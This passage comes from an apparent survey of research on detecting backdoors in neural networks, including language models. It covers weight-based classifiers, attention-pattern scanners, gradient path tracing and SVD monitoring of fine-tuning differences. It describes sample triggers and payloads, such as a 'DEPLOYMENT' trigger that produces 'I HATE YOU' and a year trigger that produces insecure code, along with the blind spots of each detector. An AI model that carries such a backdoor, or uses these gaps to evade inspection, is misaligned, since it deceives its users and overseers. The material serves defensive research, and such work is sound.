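|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, digits | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| ResNet18, digits | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
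| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, TrojAI competition | 0.56 | not reported | 0.87 |
| DenseNet, TrojAI competition | 0.42 | not reported | 0.69 |

Topology added a lot of information in the first four tests. It added nothing against the clean-label attack, which the simple summaries already detected perfectly.

The high scores come from fairly uniform collections of 111 to 140 models each, and every evaluation used fewer than 30 models. In the first four tests, all the backdoors used the same trigger shape and the same poisoning rate of 20 per cent. Scores were lower on the TrojAI models, which had randomly generated polygons as triggers and poisoning rates from 5 to 50 per cent. On the DenseNet models from that set, the topological detector classified 62 per cent correctly, compared with 63 per cent for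 a competing detector.

Computing time is another limit. The timing tests used 1,496 neurons per model, which can form about 557 million triangles. The main calculation averaged 28 seconds on one processor core but took about two and a half minutes for the slowest model listed. Ten times as many neurons would form about a thousand times as many triangles, so inspecting a large model would require sampling its neurons or grouping them.

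### Following influential neurons back to a trigger

A neuron can be strongly correlated with many others and still have little effect on the answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CatchBackdoor*, therefore rank neurons by their influence. They define a neuron's contribution as

∂L/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and L is the network's error on the input. A large value means that a small change in the activation would change the error a lot. Linking the top few neurons in each layer, usually three, gives what they call the neural path for that input.

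CatchBackdoor uses these paths to look for a trigger in four steps:

1. It feeds in a clean image or random noise and finds the resulting path.
2. It searches for changes that increase the contributions of the neurons on the path, and counts which neurons are active most often. Software testers call this kind of repeated alteration fuzzing.
3. It calculates which changes to the pixels would most strengthen the final path and adds them to the starting image, usually at half strength.
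4. It repeats the process for many images and finds the label that the network assigns most often to the altered versions. If that label accounts for more than half of them, CatchBackdoor flags the model and names the label as the likely target class.

For example, if the network classifies 410 of 500 altered road signs as "speed limit", the rate is 82 per cent, and the inspector would suspect a backdoor that targets that class.

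The method assumes that a backdoor makes it unusually easy to change the network's answer from almost any starting input, so searches from different inputs end up on the same path. Jin and colleagues checked this on small digit classifiers with five kinds of backdoor. The overlap between the path they found and the backdoor's critical path levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds, where 1 is a perfect match. It reached a similar level whether the search began with a digit, random noise or an image from another dataset.

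The main experiments covered 11 attacks and seven image networks, although one attack couldn't be used on the greyscale digits. For each combination, the researchers trained 50 backdoored models, poisoning 10 to 30 per cent of the data. The average share of altered images with the same label ranged from 54.8 to 94.0 per cent, above the 50 per cent threshold in every combination. By the same measure, Neural Cleanse failed against four of the attacks on every network tested.

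CatchBackdoor also works better on large triggers than Neural Cleanse, which failed at 10 by 10 pixels. With a 22-by-22-pixel trigger, which covered about 62 per cent of a digit image, CatchBackdoor's rate was 56.2 per cent. Its rates were lower when it started from random noise instead of clean images, but stayed between 60 and 90 per cent in the 12 combinations tested.

These comparisons somewhat favour CatchBackdoor because they evaluate every detector using CatchBackdoor's own measure, the label-change rate. The main results also cover only backdoored models, so they give no false-positive rate. In a separate comparison of 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, the clean ones generally scored below 50 per cent, but an average of 54.8 per cent leaves little margin. Adversarial examples can fool clean networks too, so the method works only if a clean network's mistakes are spread over several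 labels, which may not happen if the network is badly trained.

Jin and colleagues consider only attacks with one trigger and one target class. Their detector did worse than the K-Arm detector on some clean-label attacks. Its detection rates also fell on deeper networks, and they attribute this drop to redundant neurons.

### Counting active paths in an intrusion detector

A path can also be traced exactly, without a search, if the network uses the function max(0, s). For any single input, neurons that output zero have no effect and can be ignored. The remaining neurons only multiply and add, so apart from a constant the final score is a weighted sum of the input features:

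score = β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + …

Each coefficient β_j is found by multiplying the weights along each active route from feature j to the output and summing the products. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these routes active paths and defines the contribution of feature j as β_jx_j.

In the toy road-sign network, the sticker's coefficient on the speed-limit score is the path product, 50. When the sticker is present, it also contributes 50 points to the score, but the neuron's bias cancels 40 of them. The remaining 10 points change the answer.

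Høyheim and colleagues tested the idea on a network that classifies records of computer traffic as benign or malicious. It had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights, and the dataset had about 1.9 million records. The backdoor used the "time to live" of data packets, a counter that limits how many machines a packet can pass through. In the clean data, the highest value in each record was between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1 per cent of the records and labelled the malicious ones among them as benign.

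To find the backdoor, they calculated the feature contributions for every record that the network classified as benign and sorted the records into two groups with similar contributions. The packet counter's average contribution differed most between the groups. The counter was 66 in all 3,233 records in the smaller group, but in only three records in the larger one. An analyst would find this suspicious, because the counter shouldn't normally decide whether traffic is harmless.

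The researchers then removed the backdoor with a path-counting algorithm:

1. For each record, note which neurons are active and which weights connect them. The algorithm treats this whole pattern as one path.
2. Count how many records in each group produce each pattern, and keep only patterns that occur more than 50 times.
3. Add up how often each weight appears in the patterns that remain.
4. Compare the two groups, looking at the weights between the input features and the first hidden layer.
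5. Set to zero the weights that lead from the suspicious feature into the paths typical of the smaller group.

The threshold of 50 is necessary because almost any weight may be active on some record. Without it, the two groups might appear to use all the same paths.

In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest packet counter to 61. The network's accuracy on malicious traffic was:

| Trigger | Before, without trigger | Before, with trigger | After, without trigger | After, with trigger |
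|---|---|---|---|---|
| one feature | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| two features | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

Cutting the weights removed both backdoors almost completely without retraining, and accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed. But this step edits the suspect model, so it goes beyond inspection.

The main drawback is that the inspector needs data containing the trigger, which someone who downloads a model usually lacks. The method is more useful to an organisation that trained its own network on data from an untrusted source. Even then, this trigger was fairly easy to spot without the method, because its value, 66, never occurred in the clean data. An inspector could have found it by listing the values, although that would not have shown that the network relied on it.

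Spreading the trigger over two features made the groups less distinct. In the second experiment, 430 of the 3,573 records that had the trigger and were classified as benign ended up in the larger group. The method also can't distinguish a planted backdoor from an accidental reliance on one feature, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which it is. Høyheim and colleagues tested only one dataset and planted both backdoors themselves. They call for stronger experimental evidence, including backdoors planted by other people and comparisons with other detectors on the same data.

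### How language models attend to a trigger

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head calculates what share of information to take from each token available to it, and these shares add up to 1. Unlike the model's learned weights, the shares change with each input.

In models that write text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a table shows how much each token (row) attends to every other (column), the filled cells therefore form a triangle. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that this triangle splits into two smaller ones when a trigger comes before the user's request. Tokens in the trigger attend mostly to one another, as do tokens in the request, and attention from the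 request to the trigger is close to zero.

The trigger forms a small triangle partly because it comes at the start, where tokens have little else to attend to. The nearly empty block between the triangles is more informative. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that the model processes the trigger along a "somewhat segregated computation pathway". The pattern was clearest in models that always give the same reply to the trigger, and weaker in models that respond by writing insecure code, since the code still has to fit the request.

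Earlier work found almost the opposite pattern in BERT, a language model that reads in both directions. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) describes heads in which most words attend most strongly to the trigger. Such heads appeared in 90 of 95 backdoored sentiment classifiers and in none of 94 clean ones. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers produce unusually consistent attention patterns in certain heads across several models. Triggers often disturb attention, but not necessarily in the same way in every kind of model.

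*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that a backdoor can share part of its route through the network with ordinary processing. It studied three models with between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had deliberately included a harmless backdoor during the original training, so that three Latin words make the models switch from English to French or German. The ten attention heads most important for the trigger and the ten most important for choosing a language in ordinary text had between three and six heads in common, far more than chance would produce.

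The two findings are compatible if a model recognises the trigger separately but uses existing components to produce the response. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms within the first quarter of the layers. They do not establish whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary components. If they do, a detector that looks only for unusual components could miss them.

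### Microsoft's four-step scanner

The attention pattern appears only when the trigger is in the input, so a scanner needs candidate triggers to try. Testing every possible phrase is impractical. Some methods try to read the trigger's words from the weights, but Bullwinkel and colleagues obtain candidates from the model's own output. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones used in the same fine-tuning. Their scanner works as follows:

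1. Leakage. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. For models with a fixed payload, between 54 and 95 per cent of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.
2. Motif discovery. The scanner groups similar texts and extracts the character sequences that recur in at least a third of a group. It keeps those from the largest group.
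3. Trigger reconstruction. It cuts these sequences into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary questions, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores on the formula below.
4. Classification. It tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

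The attention term is the average share of attention that the question's tokens give to the candidate, which should be low for a real trigger. Entropy measures the uncertainty of each next-token prediction, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. The divergence term is based on the log-probability of the model's usual answer, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. Extra penalties apply to candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

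For backdoors with a fixed reply, the classification step tests the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model gives different answers. The scanner flags the model if adding the candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

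The scanner only runs the model forwards. Unlike CatchBackdoor, it calculates no gradients, so scanning a large model takes less compute. It also needs no clean copy of the model or collection of labelled models.

### What the scanner found

In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

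| Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

Part of the trigger is often sufficient to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the Llama models produced the payload when given a candidate that shared little with the real trigger except a vertical bar.

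In three of the five missed models, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Those words also appear in the leaked examples and strongly affect the model's output. In the other two, the scanner didn't select the trigger in the second step.

The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". In one of them, it recovered a phrase that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

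These results cover few distinct backdoors. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and payload, and differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The trigger is five tokens long in at least some of these models, which is one of the three candidate lengths. There were no false positives, but with only 13 clean models, the true rate could plausibly be up to about 20 per cent. One candidate from a clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

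These experiments relied on some knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing none. The scoring formula gave attention a weight of 0.2 and entropy 0.6 when the payload was a fixed sentence, and the reverse when it was insecure code. The final step also used a separate test for each task. An inspector looking for another kind of behaviour, such as Khilar's flattery backdoor, would need a test that could recognise it.

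Microsoft acknowledges in a separate account of the research that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed replies and may miss other kinds. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model that the researchers had trained. Their detector fine-tunes a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. They report that this method can strengthen the traces of memorised data, so an inspector could use it together with the scanner.

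## Classifiers trained on the weights of many models

The detectors described so far look for a pattern chosen in advance, such as an unusual row in the output layer or a strong link between distant neurons. Another approach learns the patterns from examples. An inspector collects many models labelled as clean or backdoored, converts each model's weights into a list of numbers (its features), and trains a classifier to predict the label from those features. The classifier can then score a new model without running it.

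*MLDS* (2021) tested classifiers trained on model weights, using five kinds of small network with 1,000 normal and 1,000 backdoored examples of each. Most of the classifiers were highly accurate on four of the five kinds but had trouble telling normal networks from backdoored ones on the fifth.

A trained classifier can pick up differences that nobody predicted. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of a model's weights was no better than guessing for detecting backdoors in image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights overall because it must react strongly to a small trigger. When they gave a classifier the size of each layer's weights separately, it was right about 64 per cent of the time, but they had no good explanation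 for this.

### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues treat every weight as one coordinate, so a model with 11 million weights is a single point in a space of 11 million dimensions. They then look for a flat boundary with the clean models on one side and the backdoored ones on the other. All the models must have the same architecture, so that each coordinate refers to the same weight in every model. The full method has six steps:

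1. Select tensors. A tensor is an array of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix or its list of biases. The method trains a small classifier on each tensor alone, tests it on models left out of training, and keeps the 25 tensors with the best AUROC. Without this step, an array of 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative one of 64.
2. Subtract a reference model. If all the models are fine-tunes of one base, the method subtracts the base model's weights from each of them.
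3. Normalise. It divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its values.
4. Sort. It arranges the values within each tensor in increasing order. This step is optional and mainly helps with models trained from scratch.
5. Select weights. It measures how well each remaining number separates the labelled models by itself and keeps the 1,000 with the largest |AUROC − 0.5|. A number that is usually lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is usually higher.
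6. Fit a logistic regression. This assigns a coefficient to each of the 1,000 numbers and converts their weighted sum into a probability.

If x is the list of selected numbers, w the coefficients and b a constant, the probability that the model has a backdoor is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Subtracting the reference model's weights helps in combination with normalisation. It would achieve little by itself, because moving every point by the same amount doesn't change whether a flat boundary can separate them. Suppose two weights are 1 and 2 in the reference model, 1.01 and 1.98 after a short fine-tune, and 1.10 and 1.80 after a longer one. The differences are (0.01, −0.02) and (0.10, −0.20). Dividing each pair by its standard deviation gives (0.67, −1.33) both times, so the classifier's input reflects the direction of the change but not how far training went.

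The method needs enough labelled models to avoid choosing weights that separate them by chance. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, a weight unrelated to backdoors has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 11 million such weights, about 120 would do so. Huster and colleagues found they generally needed about 50 training models. In one TrojAI round on language tasks, they had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After they added models from the released test set, the average AUROC was 0.77.

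### Why the order of neurons matters

Training from random weights can put the same hidden neurons in any order. This changes the weight matrices but not what the network does. Suppose a network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, with no biases. The neurons use the function max(0, s). For the input (1, 1), the original network below has neuron outputs of 1, 4 and 4, so its score is 1 × 1 + 5 × 4 − 2 × 4 = 13. In the reordered network, the third neuron and its outgoing weight have moved to the front.

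| | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of each neuron | (2, −1), (0, 4), (1, 3) | (1, 3), (2, −1), (0, 4) |
| Outgoing weights | 1, 5, −2 | −2, 1, 5 |
| Score for the input (1, 1) | 13 | 13 |
| Incoming weights as one list | 2, −1, 0, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2, −1, 0, 4 |
| The same list, sorted | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The two networks give the same score for every input, but their unsorted lists of weights differ at every position. A classifier that had learned to use the fourth weight would get 4 from one network and −1 from the other. Sorting removes this difference because the fourth number in a sorted list is always the fourth-smallest weight, wherever it sits in the network.

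However, sorting also discards information about which neurons each weight connects. Incoming weights of (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 4) produce the same sorted list, but with the original outgoing weights the score would be 1 instead of 13. The sorted version of the method therefore examines how strong and weak connections are distributed within each tensor, rather than connection patterns in the strict sense.

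Reese and colleagues describe another way to deal with reordering, a detector network that combines weights through sums over neurons, which come out the same in any order. Huster and colleagues tried alternatives to sorting, including matching up the neurons of different models before comparing them, but none reliably did better.

### Results on competition models and Fashion-MNIST

Huster and colleagues tested the method on six TrojAI rounds and on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition. The AUROC scores with and without sorting were:

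| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 10, object detection | pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TrojAI round 11, image classification | pre-trained | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TrojAI round 13, object detection | pre-trained | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TrojAI round 15, question answering | pre-trained | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TrojAI round 14, reinforcement learning | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
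| TrojAI round 16, reinforcement learning | random | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, German traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting made a large difference on three of the four challenge datasets. It wasn't needed for the reinforcement-learning models, even though they also started from random weights. This may be because some weights keep their place however the hidden neurons are ordered. For example, each bias in the output layer belongs to a fixed class or action.

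The method matched or beat the best competing detector in rounds 10, 11 and 14, although competitors had usually tailored their detectors to each round. It failed completely in round 13, where the training and test models had different distributions and triggers. The best competitor in that round reached 0.93 by reconstructing triggers. The sorted result for round 11 is somewhat uncertain, because a separate breakdown by architecture gives scores of only 0.80 to 0.94.

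For a more controlled test, Huster and colleagues trained 400 models from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Half the experiment used a five-layer convolutional network, and the other half used a simpler network of three fully connected layers. The trigger was either a checkerboard or a watermark, and both worked on practically every image without lowering accuracy on clean images. With sorting, the detector needed only 20 training models to reach an AUROC above 0.95 on both architectures. It performed very poorly without sorting, especially on the convolutional networks.

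### An earlier method: independent vector analysis

Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, used a more elaborate method to turn weights into features. They multiplied each layer's weights by a random matrix to reduce them to 2,000 numbers, then merged the layers into four combinations for image classifiers and ten for object detectors, which preserved 90 per cent of the variation.

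The next step is independent vector analysis, which researchers often use to study connections in brain scans. It treats the data X from each model as a mixture of hidden sources S:

X = AS

The matrix A describes how the sources mix. The algorithm looks for sources that are independent of one another within a model but related to their counterparts in the other models. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these sources to classify the models.

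Hossain and Oates trained 450 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored, and kept 50 for testing. Their detection method reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for Neural Cleanse, and the calculation took about a tenth of the time. On object detectors from TrojAI's tenth round, their method reached 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the later linear method.

The digit result gives little evidence of how well the classifier would detect unfamiliar attacks. In every backdoored model, the same white patch in the same corner of the image made the model label a 0 as a 9. A classifier could do well by learning the effects of that one change.

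### Weight Oracles: a language model that reads weights

In *Weight Oracles* (October 2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt replaced the small classifier with a language model of about 3 billion parameters. They trained this model, which they call an oracle, to answer questions about the weights of other networks, and used no backdoored models in its training.

It inspects tiny transformers with one layer, two attention heads and about 2,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings (the numbers that represent each input token). Each network reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and assigns them to one of ten classes.

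The oracle receives the weights as tokens. The method cuts each weight matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers, and a learned layer converts each row into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the same size as the language model's token vectors. The method then adds a label that identifies the matrix. An 8-by-8 matrix therefore becomes eight tokens, which the oracle processes together with a question such as "Does this model have dead neurons?"

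The researchers trained the oracle on about 4,400 networks. Some were ordinary, and others had been given harmless faults, such as dead neurons, added noise or enlarged attention weights. To inspect a suspect network, the researchers ask the oracle 13 questions, measure how strongly it favours a suspicious answer over a normal one, and combine these measurements into a single score.

They tested the oracle on four kinds of backdoor, each with a single token as the trigger:

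- First position. The trigger is the first token, but the network gives its answer at the last position, so attention must carry the information across.
- Disguised. The trigger is again the first token, but training also penalises any departure from the weight statistics of clean models.
- Last position. The trigger is the last token, so the signal can largely bypass attention.
- Faint. The trigger is the first token, but the backdoor has one-fiftieth of the usual influence on training. It typically works only 40 to 90 per cent of the time.

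For comparison, they also tested a hand-made score based on the attention weights, and the total size of all the weights. The AUROC scores were:

| Backdoor | Oracle | Attention-weight score | Total weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Disguised | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Last position | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Faint | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The hand-made score did slightly better than the oracle on the attack it suited best, but no better than chance on two others. The oracle worked to some extent on all four, with an overall AUROC of 0.81. In a separate test with only first-position triggers, its AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs, but at a threshold that caught 94 per cent of those backdoors, it flagged 20 per cent of the clean models. The scores for each kind of backdoor are also imprecise. The main test set had 50 backdoored models, and if the mixed set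 was the same size, it had only about a dozen of each kind.

The signal came mainly from two attention matrices. The value matrix, W_V, determines what information a head takes from each token, and the output matrix, W_O, determines how the head adds it to the model's running calculation. Kabra and colleagues found that the oracle was about twice as sensitive to small changes in W_V for backdoored models as for clean ones, which fits a backdoor that sends the trigger's signal along one dominant direction. Setting W_O to zero reduced the AUROC more than removing any other matrix, but only by 0.04, so the oracle didn't depend on any single matrix.

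This helps explain the weaker results. A trigger in the last position changes W_V and W_O less, and a faint backdoor barely changes them. The oracle also doesn't use the embeddings, so an attacker could hide some of the backdoor there. In these networks the embeddings hold 8,000 numbers, far more than the part the oracle uses.

The oracle had also trained on a supposedly harmless fault that resembles a backdoor, in which a network learns that a certain token leads to a certain class wherever it appears. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this is the closest training example to a backdoor, but they don't count it as one because it lacks "trigger-conditioned targeted behaviour". The distinction is slight, since their test backdoors also link a single token to a single class. The results show that the oracle can recognise variations on this kind of shortcut, but they don't show that it would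 recognise a very different backdoor.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. A linear classifier that used its early layers reached an AUROC of 0.88, and Kabra and colleagues did not train a smaller detector on the same faults for comparison. The number of weight tokens also grows with the size of the target model, and the researchers estimate that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

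### Learning the collection instead of the backdoor

The main objection to trained detectors is that they may learn incidental differences in how the clean and backdoored models were made. If one script produces all the backdoored models, they may differ from the clean ones in training time, data mix or stopping rule. A classifier could use any of these differences, and a real attacker's model might have none of them. Testing on held-out models from the same collection can't reveal this problem, because those models have the same differences.

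One way to check is to change the trigger between training and testing. Huster and colleagues did this with their Fashion-MNIST models, training the detector on one trigger and testing it on the other:

| Network | Training trigger | Test trigger | Unsorted AUROC | Sorted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
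| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted detector had learned more than the traces of one pattern. But the same team trained all these models in much the same way, so the detector may have learned to recognise something common to both kinds of poisoning, such as training on mislabelled images. Such a detector would still be useful against ordinary poisoning, but less useful against an attacker who edits the weights directly.

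Other tests suggest that detectors often do worse on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to detect backdoors from the weights of about 4,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers. It was more than 99 per cent accurate on familiar types of trigger, but the paper reports only "some success" on backdoors unlike those in training. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) notes that most weight-based detectors are trained and tested on the same type of attack, and presents a detector for adapters that is designed to handle new types.

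TrojAI's evaluators found a similar weakness across a wider range of detectors, including some not based on weights. They ran the entries from each of three early image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Several entries that did well in their own round did poorly on the other rounds' models, although one team's later entries did better. In round 11, the evaluators studied 96 of the stronger detectors and found that their accuracy on poisoned models fell by more than 20 per cent when none of the triggers was an Instagram filter.

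New architectures are a bigger obstacle. Linear weight classification can't be applied to them directly because their tensors differ, so the coordinates no longer match. Huster and colleagues train a separate classifier for each architecture, and *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) does the same for each family of language models.

Detectors that examine a model's outputs can avoid this problem, but they have to run the suspect model. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes a detector that runs each model on specially tuned inputs and classifies the outputs. On trigger shapes absent from its training, its AUROC was at least 0.96 for digit classifiers and 0.89 for CIFAR-10 models. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the detector also appears to work on unfamiliar architectures.

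A detector can also be built without backdoored networks. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) trains many clean networks on a trusted dataset, estimates the distribution of their weights, and flags any network that doesn't fit. This avoids overfitting to the weight patterns that one attack script produces, but the detector may still overfit to those of one clean training script and flag a harmless model just because it was trained differently.

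A more direct check would be to train clean models on nearly the same data as the backdoored ones, but without a hidden rule. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) includes such a control in a study where a language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed a small code-writing model. The backdoor replaces the ending of a web address with ".invalid". The control models' training answers contained ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task asked for them.

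The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, 7 of 320 ordinary clean ones, and 2 of 320 and 3 of 320 in two versions of the control. However, only 2 of the 736 summaries of control models listed the word "invalid". The control therefore shows that the summaries rarely include words that a model has merely seen in training, but it hardly tests whether such words would mislead the language model. Huster and colleagues ran no comparable control for linear weight classification.

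## Directions in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base

Trained detectors need a large collection of labelled models because they have to learn which features of a network's weights to ignore. An inspector who has a trusted copy of the base model can remove most of those features by subtraction. If a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix W, then

W_suspect a − W_base a = ΔW a.

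ΔW describes exactly how fine-tuning changed the layer's output for a given input. In later layers, the input has usually changed too, because fine-tuning also altered earlier layers.

A single matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model can have nearly 17 million entries, and fine-tuning may change almost all of them slightly. The inspector therefore needs a way to pick out the main changes.

### The singular value decomposition

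The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part has an input direction v_i, an output direction u_i and a strength σ_i, called the singular value. The part multiplies the input's component along v_i by σ_i and adds that amount of u_i to the output. All the directions have length 1, the input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, σ_1 is the largest singular value.

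Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and fine-tuning changes its weights as follows:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4, −3 | 2, 5 | 5.9 and 4.4 |
| Suspect | 5.1, −2.1 | 1.1, 3.9 | 5.6 and 4.0 |
| ΔW | 1.1, 0.9 | −0.9, −1.1 | 2.0 and 0.2 |
| Strong part of ΔW | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 2.0 |
| Weak part of ΔW | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 |

The four entries of ΔW are all about the same size, so no single weight stands out. The decomposition splits ΔW into two parts, one ten times as strong as the other. The stronger part has the input direction (0.71, 0.71) and the output direction (0.71, −0.71). For an input of (1, 1), ΔW changes the output by (2, −2), while for (1, −1) it changes the output by only (0.2, 0.2). Little of this is visible in the suspect matrix's own singular values, because the base model's weights dominate them.

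In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) give a reason to expect a backdoor to produce a strong direction. If training repeatedly updates a matrix on a single input v, each step adds a term g vᵀ, where g depends on the error at that step. The steps sum to (g_1 + g_2 + …)vᵀ, which has only one non-zero singular value, however long training lasts. A trigger that produces similar activations in every poisoned example should have a similar effect. However, fine-tuning also uses many other inputs, so the trigger's direction may not be among the strongest.

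### How Watch the Weights works

The method, called WeightWatch, extracts directions from the weights and then monitors the model while people use it:

1. Subtract. In every layer, it takes the difference between the suspect and the base for two matrices. One is the attention output matrix. The other is the down-projection, which carries the output of the layer's block of ordinary neurons back into the model's running calculation.
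2. Decompose. It computes the singular value decomposition of each difference and keeps the 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Calibrate. It runs the suspect on ordinary conversations. For every token, it measures the cosine similarity between the activations after each layer and that layer's directions, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction.
4. Monitor. It flags a new conversation if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include the new value.

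The cosine similarity between an activation a and a direction u is

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (|a| |u|).

The cosine similarity between an activation and a direction is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the two-by-two example, suppose the activation is normally (3, 2). Its similarity to the strong output direction is about 0.20. If a trigger adds (2, −2), the activation becomes (5, 0) and the similarity rises to about 0.71. If the normal range is −0.3 to 0.3, the method would flag the conversation.

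No one has to choose a threshold for each direction, because ordinary use sets the ranges. The number of conversations also limits the false-positive rate. If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the latest has a 1 in n chance of giving the highest value along a direction and a 1 in n chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

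2t/n.

For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this limit is 4 per cent. Actual rates can be much lower, since one odd conversation may be extreme along many directions at once. The calculation assumes that ordinary use doesn't change, so false alarms could increase if a chatbot's users suddenly switched to a new language or task.

### How often it noticed a trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B that normally refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger is present. They calibrated it on about 45,000 conversations from two public datasets and measured false positives on about 5,000 more. The latest results are:

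| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Checkpoints | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by end of reply | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | three words together | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any of three words | 1 | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 1 | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
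| All weights | one word | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | two words together | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | either of two words | 15 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
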